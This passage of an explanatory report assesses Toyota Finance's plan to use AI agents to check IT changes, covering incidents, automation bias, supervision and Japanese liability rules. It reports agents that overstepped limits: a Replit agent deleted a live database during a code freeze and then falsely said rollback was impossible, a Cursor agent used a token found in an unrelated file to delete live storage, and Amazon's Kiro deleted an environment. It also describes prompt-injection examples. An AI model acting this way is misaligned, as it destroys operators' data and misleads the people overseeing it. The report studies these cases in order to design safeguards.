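Toyota Finance's systems may also differ from those in the tests. Most of the live tests ran on Kubernetes, where an agent can inspect almost everything through standard commands. Toyota Finance has existed since 1988 and may well have older systems, such as mainframes that run long chains of jobs overnight, though it hasn't publicly described any. Good results on Kubernetes would be weak evidence that agents can handle such systems.

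The companies haven't named the model, so even a perfectly matched benchmark wouldn't give us a score for the agents at Toyota Finance. On Fu and colleagues' tasks, average pass rates ranged from 26% to 59% depending on the model and the software around it. Gao and colleagues found that changing only the model could change the score by more than 25 percentage points.

A system that works at one company may also need to be rebuilt for another. Royal Bank of Canada's system was designed for change requests at a large financial institution. That is about as close to Toyota Finance's situation as any published example, but its developers still expect that another organisation would have to extract the features again, recalibrate the scores and retrain the model on its own data.

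## What can go wrong, and can human supervision catch it?

In the best-known accidents with AI agents in live systems, an agent deleted something. If Toyota Finance's agents only advise, they are more likely to fail by missing a risk, or by raising so many false alarms that engineers stop reading them. People can catch many of an agent's mistakes if they have its output and enough time to check it, but they are much worse at noticing when it has failed to warn them.

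### Agents that deleted live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was testing a Replit agent that builds programs from a user's description. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing on the live system should change. The agent still deleted the live database, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported, based on Lemkin's posts. Nothing blocked the agent's commands, so the freeze was apparently just an instruction.

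The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back. He tried anyway and got it back. If he had believed the agent, he might have spent weeks rebuilding the records. Even an agent that can't delete anything could give the same false advice.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that his company's agent had done it and said it should never have been possible. Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Masad also promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. It's less clear why the agent ran the commands. When Lemkin asked, it replied that it had panicked after some queries returned nothing, but a model's account of its own reasons may be false.

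An agent can obtain access that nobody meant to give it, as happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder describes the accident in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job on a test system when it found that some login details didn't match. It looked for a token (a digital key) and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the holder to delete storage. The agent used it to delete the storage that held the live database, which took nine seconds.

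The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped his customers reconstruct newer bookings from payments, calendars and emails. The cloud provider, Railway, later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

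Crane blamed Cursor, whose safety rules hadn't stopped the agent, and Railway, whose system deleted live data without asking for confirmation. He also said Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but concedes that customers couldn't easily tell which to pick. Customers who deleted storage through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The programming interface the agent used had no such delay, so Railway added one.

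The third accident happened at Amazon in December 2025, when engineers at its cloud division, AWS, let the company's Kiro coding agent change a live system and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The system was down for 13 hours, according to four people quoted in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Employees said that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that nobody required the usual approval from a second person before the change.

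Amazon calls this user error. It says someone had misconfigured an access role, which could have caused the same trouble with any tool or with a person typing commands. Only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, went down, and only in one of 39 regions. No customer contacted Amazon about it. The company told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". AWS has since required peer review for access to live systems.

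Both explanations can be true, because the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose to delete. Amazon's argument covers only the permissions. An engineer with the same access might have looked for a smaller repair, though Amazon says it has seen no evidence that AI tools make more mistakes. The newspaper attributed two outages to AI tools at AWS, but an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the other one happened elsewhere in Amazon.

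A read-only account would have prevented the deletions at Replit and AWS. At PocketOS, it would have helped only if the agent had not had access to another token. Toyota Finance could therefore rule out most such accidents by giving its agents read-only accounts and keeping passwords out of the files they read.

### When the advice is wrong

Another Amazon incident is closer to what Toyota Finance has announced. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in March 2026, after several failures of its shopping website, Amazon traced one to "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent had taken from an old internal wiki. The engineer who acted on the advice already had permission to change the website, so the agent didn't need any.

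The role of AI in the other failures is disputed. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported that a briefing note for the meeting about them listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors behind a "trend of incidents". Fortune (2026) reported that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI, and that the underlying cause of that incident was a system that let a team's mistake spread too far.

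Companies often have old wiki pages. An engineer who has worked there for years may know that a page is out of date, but an agent may have no way to tell unless the page has a date or another document contradicts it. Toyota Finance's runbooks and schedules could mislead an agent in the same way if they are out of date.

The agent can give wrong advice about a change in two ways. It might miss a clash and report that the change is safe, which could cause an outage. Or it might report a clash that doesn't exist, which takes up some of an engineer's time and may delay a useful change. A single false alarm does little harm, but after hundreds of them engineers can start to ignore the agent.

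Someone could also deliberately mislead an agent through prompt injection. Bhakti Pitre, who works on AI security at ServiceNow, gave an example in Anthony (2026), *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*. An agent that is allowed to offer customers a 10% discount reads a planted instruction and starts offering 100%.

People would soon notice if customers were getting everything free. They would find it harder to notice a sentence planted in a change request, such as "the schedule check for this item is complete", if its only effect was a missing warning. Anyone who can edit the documents could write one, including a hurried contractor who means no harm. Companies can reduce this risk by controlling who may edit the runbooks and by using ordinary software, rather than the model, to confirm that the agent looked up the schedule.

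### Jidoka and the broken thread

According to Dina, the head of finance IT at Toyota Systems called the project jidoka, or automation with a human touch. Jidoka sounds the same as the ordinary Japanese word for automation, but Toyota writes it with a character that includes the symbol for a person.

The idea comes from self-stopping looms. On an automatic loom, each lengthwise thread can hold up a small piece of metal. If the thread breaks, the metal drops and triggers a mechanism that stops the loom. A worker then ties the thread and restarts the loom.

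This works because a broken thread always makes the metal fall, whether or not the worker is paying attention, and there is little doubt about what went wrong. A shortage of disk space, like the one that stopped Toyota's plants in 2023, can give a similarly clear signal, because a program can compare the space a job needs with the space available.

A missed dependency may produce no warning. If an outdated map omits the billing job, the agent's mistaken all-clear looks the same as a correct one.

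Stopping is also more complicated in IT. A stopped loom just makes less cloth, but a database change stopped halfway may leave the data in a worse state than finishing it would. The agents would be most useful before a change begins, when a pause usually does little harm, though postponing a security fix still leaves the weakness open for longer.

Toyota Finance could make the comparison fit better by treating missing information as a fault. If the agent couldn't find the schedule for one of the affected systems, or if nobody had confirmed an entry in the dependency map for a year, the change would wait for a person. Fixed alarms after the change could also make the comparison fit better. For example, a lender that normally posts thousands of repayments by 03:30 could set an alarm to go off if it had posted none by then. Neither method depends on the agent detecting its own mistake.

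### Do people notice when the software is wrong?

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking for themselves. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to do a simulated flying task while watching a set of gauges. Some had a usually reliable computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention.

Students with the aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it noticed 97%. Both groups could see the gauges, so the aid seems to have made people look at them less. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though they had been told in training that the gauges were always correct.

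The students may have cared less about an imaginary aircraft than engineers care about a lender's database, but professionals make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast X-rays to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

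Experience therefore helped but didn't solve the problem. At companies where the people who understand the old systems are retiring, the remaining engineers will be less able to tell when an agent is wrong.

Neither experiment involved IT changes, and an engineer has some advantages over a radiologist. If an agent reports a clash and quotes the rule and the schedule, the engineer can check both in a minute. But if the agent reports no clash, it has nothing comparable to quote, so the engineer can only check the report by repeating the search the agent was supposed to save them. Engineers will probably do that carefully for the first few weeks, then less carefully after seeing many correct reports.

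### How many warnings would be right?

Suppose a company plans 1,000 changes, of which 30 would cause harm, and an agent flags 80% of the harmful changes and 10% of the harmless ones. It catches 24 harmful changes and misses 6, but it also flags 97 harmless ones, so only 24 of its 121 flags are right. The second column shows the results if the agent flags only 2% of the harmless changes. The review time is based on an engineer spending half an hour on each flag.

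| | 10% of harmless changes flagged | 2% of harmless changes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes caught | 24 | 24 |
| False alarms | 97 | About 19 |
| Total flags | 121 | About 43 |
| Share of flags that are right | 20% | 55% |
| Harmful changes missed | 6 | 6 |
| Time to review the flags | About 60 hours | About 22 hours |

An engineer who opens a warning will find a real problem more than half the time at the lower false-alarm rate, but only one time in five at the higher rate. Both agents catch the same number of harmful changes, so a supplier that reported only the share caught would make them look equally good.

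The noisier agent could easily prevent less harm. If engineers get so used to false alarms that they dismiss a third of its real warnings, they stop 16 harmful changes. A quieter agent that catches only 21 might do better, because if engineers dismiss just one in seven of its real warnings, they stop 18. A company choosing how sensitive to make its agent has to consider how its staff will react, which it can learn only by watching them use it.

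Reducing false alarms doesn't help catch the six harmful changes that the agent misses. At the 10% false-alarm rate, 879 changes have no flag, and 6 of them are harmful, or about 1 in 147. That is better than the original 30 in 1,000, but an engineer who carefully rereads the unflagged plans will nearly always find nothing, and is likely to stop reading them.

The agent's benefit depends on how many harmful changes the engineers caught without it. Suppose they used to catch half, so 15 got through. If they act on every correct flag and review everything else as carefully as before, they should catch about 3 of the 6 harmful changes the agent misses, and the other 3 get through. If they stop reviewing unflagged plans, all 6 get through.

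In this example, a company with an over-trusted agent would still be better off than one with no agent, but only because the agent catches more harmful changes than the engineers did. If it caught 40% of them and the engineers stopped checking for themselves, 18 would get through, three more than before.

The estimate of 3 also assumes that the engineers and the agent make unrelated mistakes. If they all rely on the same outdated dependency map, the engineers may miss the same six changes even if they review carefully.

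### What surveys of executives can tell us

In the survey of 685 chief information officers that Dina cites, 81% "lack full oversight" of agents that employees built outside formal channels. An IT department will almost by definition not know everything about software it never approved, and a company that tracked nine out of ten such agents would still lack *full* oversight. The survey therefore doesn't show that supervision is failing almost everywhere, and it has little bearing on Toyota Finance's agents, which come through a formal project.

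The 72% who can't "consistently confirm" that agents deliver what was intended are more relevant, but "consistently" is also a demanding standard. A company that checked its agents' results thoroughly, but only once every three months, might answer no.

Dataiku, which sponsored the survey, sells a product meant to address the problems the survey found. The product, Cobuild, builds agents and other AI applications with governance "baked in" and lets staff inspect and approve them before they go live. Dataiku's chief executive said the results meant that almost nobody could fire an agent, but nearly half of the officers in the same survey had retired more than 20 agents that year.

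An earlier Dataiku survey also produced a figure of 81% and is easy to confuse with this one. Dataiku (2026) published it in February, after Harris Poll questioned 600 chief information officers. In it, 81% were concerned that AI built by ordinary employees could expose sensitive data. That figure measures worry about the future rather than what the officers could see.

Other surveys have had similar results. In an IBM study (2026), two thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. IBM, too, sells AI governance software, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if both pollsters were disinterested.

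*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey by the news site VentureBeat. In August 2026, 56% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents said they let some changes go live based only on automated tests, or were preparing to allow it within a year. In July the figure was 75%. Companies rarely change their minds that quickly, so part of the fall may come from a different mix of respondents. Even the lower figure means that many companies expect to make at least some changes without human review, which goes well beyond flagging risks.

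### Which kinds of supervision work?

Watching an agent on a dashboard is probably the weakest kind of human supervision. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and nobody can read a log, understand it and press a button in that time. Pitre argues for different degrees of stopping an agent, from pausing one that has stopped producing results to cutting off one that gives away free goods. That's sensible, but someone first has to notice that the agent is misbehaving, and one that misses clashes could run for months before anyone does.

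Approval before a change gives people time to think. AWS made peer review mandatory after the Kiro outage, which suggests that its engineers thought the lack of review mattered. We don't know how many accidents the new reviews have prevented. British financial firms give reason for caution, since their review boards seldom rejected a major change.

A second reviewer helps most when that person works independently. The experiments above suggest that a reviewer who reads the agent's all-clear before the plan will be less thorough. A company could ask the reviewer to record any concerns before seeing the agent's report. This takes longer, so it makes sense mainly for the most important systems.

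Checking a random sample of unflagged plans would reveal very little. In the example above, a 5% sample would contain about 44 of the 879 unflagged plans and, on average, only 0.3 harmful ones. Most samples would contain none, and staff might wrongly conclude that the agent misses nothing. Mixing in some old plans with known faults would work better. It would also keep the engineers alert, because they would know that some plans with no warning were faulty.

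Staged rollout means making a change to a small part of the system first and extending it only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage even if nobody spots a fault in advance. If a lender updates its app for 2% of customers and the update is faulty, the other 98% never see the problem. When the Japanese payment-clearing organisation moved both its centres to a new system at the same time rather than in stages, one programming mistake disrupted transfers at about ten banks.

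Some changes are harder to roll out in stages. A lender can't rebuild 2% of a single customer database, although it can rehearse on a full-size copy. A fault may also stay hidden until after the rollout is complete. For example, a month-long staged rollout in June won't reveal that a change has broken a job that prepares tax documents every December.

Being able to reverse a change helps with mistakes that nobody catches beforehand, whether a person or an agent made them. Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, works even if nobody predicted the mistake. When Railway (2026) announced the delay, it said that a person hesitates before a bad command, while an agent simply calls the next tool. The evidence for reversal in general is also fairly strong. In the study of generative AI cloud services, engineers ended about 15% of incidents by rolling back software or configuration.

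But somebody has to test the reversal before it's needed. One large Japanese bank tried to force-stop an overloaded job and only then discovered that its procedure didn't work on that job. At PocketOS, Crane believed that the backups were lost with the database. Abdelwahab says they only looked unavailable, and that Railway kept other copies elsewhere. A rehearsal would have shown both companies how long recovery took and what customers would see in the meantime.

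Changes are hardest to reverse once money has moved. Restoring last night's database also erases the records of this morning's payments, unless the company has kept a separate copy of them. Restoring the database also can't recall a letter that told a borrower they had missed a repayment. A finance company therefore has good reason to give changes that affect payments the most careful human review, whatever the agent reports about them.

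## Who is responsible under Japanese rules if a change fails?

Toyota Finance would have to answer to its customers and regulators, even if Kyndryl's agent missed the problem. It could then try to recover its losses from Toyota Systems or Kyndryl, but the contracts among the three companies aren't public. Japan's AI rules do little to change who is responsible.

### Which authorities supervise Toyota Finance?

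Japanese law treats buying on credit differently from borrowing money, so Toyota Finance needs separate registrations. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) supervises credit purchases. The Financial Services Agency (FSA) supervises money lending, partly through the finance ministry's regional bureaus.

| Business | Law | Toyota Finance's registration | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
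| Card purchases | Installment Sales Act | Kanto (comprehensive) No. 69 | METI |
| Credit for a single purchase, such as a car | Installment Sales Act | Kanto (individual) No. 36-4 | METI |
| Cash advances and other loans | Money Lending Business Act | Tokai Local Finance Bureau (13) No. 00172 | FSA |

The METI entries date from the end of March 2025 and the FSA entry from the end of May 2025. METI places Toyota Finance under its Chubu bureau, which covers Nagoya. Both METI registration numbers begin with Kanto, the region around Tokyo, probably because they date from when the head office was in Tokyo.

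One card can fall under both METI and the FSA. Approved cardholders can borrow cash as well as buy things under *TOYOTA TS CUBIC CARD 規約・規定集*, the terms for Toyota Finance's main card. If a server failure stopped both, Toyota Finance might have to explain the failed purchases to METI and the failed cash advances to the FSA.

Companies that sign up shops to accept cards need a further registration, according to METI's 2024 guide for applicants. Toyota Finance's card terms mention its own member shops, so it may hold this registration.

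### What do the laws require?

Some of the relevant duties are in binding laws, and others are in guidance that regulators use to judge whether a company runs its business properly.

| Subject | Binding law | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable systems | Regulators can demand information and order a company to correct breaches | The FSA expects lenders to manage the risk of system failures |
| Contractors | Credit companies and lenders must make sure that contractors do outsourced work properly | The FSA describes how lenders should select and check contractors |
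| Personal data | Companies must keep the data secure and supervise contractors that handle it | The Personal Information Protection Commission suggests suitable safeguards |
| Serious failures | Companies must report certain data breaches | The FSA asks lenders to report serious system failures as soon as they notice them |

A lender wouldn't automatically break the law by ignoring the FSA's guidance. But after an outage, the FSA could ask why the lender hadn't followed the guidance, and could order improvements if the answer showed that the lender had breached its legal duties.

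The duty to supervise contractors matters most for this project. Under the detailed rules for money lenders, a lender has to choose a contractor that can do the work, check its performance and be ready to replace it. To meet this duty, Toyota Finance would need more than a monthly report that the agents are running. It would need to know how often they miss conflicts and have a way to keep checking changes if Kyndryl withdrew the service.

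The agents may not need much personal data, since runbooks and schedules are mostly about machines, but an old incident report could contain a customer's name or card number. Toyota Finance's card terms let it give contractors the personal data they need for certain work, with safeguards. If the language model ran on servers abroad, Japan's extra rules on sending personal data overseas could also apply.

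The privacy law requires Toyota Finance to report a failed change to the commission, or to a ministry acting for it, if the change exposes card numbers or permanently destroys the records of more than 1,000 people. It doesn't require a report if cards stop working for an hour but no data leaks. The commission's guidelines allow roughly three to five days for a first report, and a full report is normally due within 30 days.

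#### The economic security law

Japan has stricter rules for card companies whose failure could disrupt the economy. Under its economic security law, the government can designate a card company for these rules if it has at least 10 million card contracts and handles at least ¥4 trillion of purchases a year. METI's guidance explains how Toyota Finance and other card companies should count contracts. For example, they should include company cards but not extra cards for family members.

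The Cabinet Office's February 2024 list has seven designated card companies, and Toyota Finance isn't one of them, though the government may have added companies since then. The law changed in 2026, and the Cabinet Office scheduled briefings that July on the new rules, so Toyota Finance could face different requirements now.

If Toyota Finance were designated, it would have to notify the government before hiring a contractor to operate or maintain its most important card systems. The government normally takes 30 days to review such a plan. METI counts fault repairs and program updates by a contractor as maintenance, but it is less clear whether an agent that only reads change plans would count.

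The company would also have to notify METI before making certain large changes itself, such as moving a critical system to the cloud or rewriting its applications in another programming language. Everyday bug fixes normally wouldn't require notification. An agent could help identify which planned changes do, but a mistake could leave the company in breach of the law.

These rules are meant to stop anyone from using a supplier's equipment or access to sabotage essential services. They wouldn't make Kyndryl liable for an accidental error by its agent.

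### Do the AI rules add anything?

The AI Promotion Act of 2025 mainly encourages research and the use of AI. Under the Act, companies that use AI in their business should try to do so actively and must cooperate with government measures. The government can investigate harmful uses and give companies guidance, but the Act contains no fines. It doesn't require a company to test an agent that checks IT changes, log the agent's actions or have a person approve its conclusions.

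The government's *AI Guidelines for Business* are more practical but not binding. Version 1.1, from March 2025, has separate advice for companies that develop AI, provide it to others or use it in their business. Kyndryl would probably be a provider and Toyota Finance a user. Toyota Systems could be either, depending on whether it runs the agents for Toyota Finance or only helps install them.

Under the guidelines, a provider should explain what its system is for and where it may fail, and a user should stay within those limits and understand how accurate the output is. If Kyndryl warned that its agent couldn't read diagrams, for example, Toyota Finance shouldn't rely on it to check a network design that exists only as a diagram.

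In March 2025, the FSA published a discussion paper setting out its first detailed views on AI in finance. It thought existing rules already covered much of financial companies' use of AI, and warned that companies could also lose out by not trying the technology. The paper creates no special duties for agents in internal IT work. If an agent contributed to an outage, the FSA could apply its ordinary expectations about system failures and contractors.

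Both the guidelines and the FSA's paper are meant to be updated as the technology changes, so later editions may set higher expectations for companies that use agents.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including logging and human oversight. Dina reports that the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, and that the Toyota Finance project wouldn't obviously fall under them. The Act treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but an agent that checks server changes doesn't decide who gets a loan. The Act may not apply to the project at all, because the work is for a Japanese company's internal systems.

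### What does the card industry require before a change?

The most specific rules for this kind of work come from the card industry. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to systems that handle card data or could affect its security. Japan's card industry expects card companies to comply with it, though it isn't a law. METI uses the industry's guidelines to judge whether these companies protect card numbers as the Installment Sales Act requires.

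Version 4.0.1 of the standard requires a company to follow a set procedure for every change to a live system within its scope. An agent could prepare much of the paperwork:

| Requirement | What an agent could prepare | What a person should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the change and a description of it | A summary of the request and the affected systems | Confirm that the summary matches the planned work |
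| Security impact | A list of affected card systems and access rules | Decide whether the risk is acceptable |
| Approval by an authorised party | A file with the plan, the evidence and any open questions | Approve or reject the change under their own name |
| Testing that the change doesn't harm security | A test plan and a summary of the results | Check that the tests covered the version going live |
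| A way to deal with failure and return to a secure state | Draft instructions for reversing the change | Rehearse the instructions |

The approval has to be traceable to someone with the authority to give it. If an agent used a manager's login to approve a change, the record would wrongly show that the manager had approved it. The agent should therefore have its own account, without the right to approve changes. The log could then show, for example, that the agent prepared the file at 14:05 and the manager approved it at 14:30.

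The standard refers to "authorized parties" and doesn't say they must be human. A company might argue that a manager authorised software to approve a narrow class of routine changes. An assessor would probably still want to know which manager set those limits and whether the change stayed within them. For a change that affects card payments, a decision by a named person is much easier to defend.

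A change can meet all five requirements and still cause an outage, because PCI DSS mainly protects card data. Toyota Finance would need its own rule requiring someone to check the schedule for clashes before approving a change.

### An invented card outage

Suppose Toyota Systems plans to replace network equipment for the system that approves or refuses Toyota Finance's card purchases, from 02:00 to 04:00 on a Sunday. A standby system normally takes over if the main one goes down, but another team has scheduled all-day maintenance on it for the same Sunday.

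Kyndryl's agent reports that there are no conflicts, and a manager at Toyota Systems approves the change. The new equipment fails, so the main system stays down until noon. Customers can't use their cards to buy things or borrow cash for ten hours, but no data is leaked.

#### Customers and regulators

Customers would complain to Toyota Finance. Under the card terms, it runs the card business, though Toyota Motor's name is also on the card, and Japanese law governs Toyota Finance's contract with the cardholder. Under that law, a company generally answers for the people and companies it uses to carry out its contracts, so Toyota Finance usually couldn't avoid responsibility to customers by blaming a contractor.

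To receive compensation, a customer would have to show that the outage broke the contract and caused a loss. Someone who paid for lunch in cash instead would have lost very little. A customer who missed a flight because they couldn't buy a ticket might have a stronger claim, but could still struggle to show that Toyota Finance should have foreseen the loss. If the terms excluded all liability for outages, Japan's Consumer Contract Act would make that clause invalid against consumers.

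A failure in the system that collects payments could do more lasting harm. Toyota Finance collects card payments from customers' bank accounts on the 2nd or 17th of the month. It can charge 14.6% a year on many late payments, and it reports late payments to a credit bureau, which keeps the record until five years after the contract ends. If a failed change stopped the collection and the system wrongly marked customers as late, Toyota Finance would have to cancel the charges and correct the credit records, which could otherwise make it harder for those customers to get a mortgage years later.

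After the hypothetical outage, Toyota Finance would probably contact METI about the purchases and the FSA's regional bureau about the cash advances. Both regulators might ask why two teams had taken the main and standby systems out of service on the same day. Replying that the agent found no conflict would be a poor answer unless Toyota Finance could also explain how it had tested the agent and what the manager had checked.

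#### Toyota Systems and Kyndryl

Toyota Finance could then seek compensation from its suppliers. It may have contracts with both Toyota Systems and Kyndryl, or only with Toyota Systems, which in turn has a contract with Kyndryl. In the second case, Toyota Finance would normally claim against Toyota Systems, which could then claim against Kyndryl.

Responsibility would depend largely on what each supplier had promised. Japanese law distinguishes a contract to deliver a finished result from a contract to do work with proper care. If Kyndryl had promised to catch every scheduling conflict, missing one would be a breach. If it had promised only to provide a carefully built advisory tool, Toyota Systems would have to show that Kyndryl had been careless. A supplier is unlikely to promise that a language model will never miss anything.

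The reason for the mistake would matter too:

| What the investigation finds | Who would have the most to explain |
|---|---|
| Toyota Systems gave the agent last month's schedule | Toyota Systems |
| The agent had the right schedule but misread it | Kyndryl, if it had promised a certain accuracy or hadn't tested the agent properly |
| Kyndryl had warned that the agent couldn't read the standby system's schedule | Whoever decided to rely on the agent anyway |
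| The agent reported the conflict, but the manager ignored it | Toyota Systems |

More than one party could be at fault. If Toyota Systems supplied an old schedule and Kyndryl's agent failed to detect that it was out of date, a court could reduce Kyndryl's share of the damages. The manager who approved the change would have to explain that decision, but Japanese courts usually limit how much an employer can recover from an employee for an honest mistake.

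IT contracts also commonly cap the supplier's liability. Suppose the outage cost Toyota Finance ¥200 million in compensation, extra staff and lost fees, and its supplier's contract capped damages at ¥30 million. Even if the supplier were entirely at fault, Toyota Finance would normally bear the other ¥170 million. Caps often don't apply to deliberate harm or gross negligence, but a single missed conflict would rarely count as either.

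Toyota Finance would also need evidence of what went wrong to claim compensation, and METI and the FSA would probably ask for it too. If the agent's logs were on Kyndryl's systems and the contract gave Toyota Finance no right to see them, it might be unable to show whether the agent had read the wrong schedule or misread the right one.
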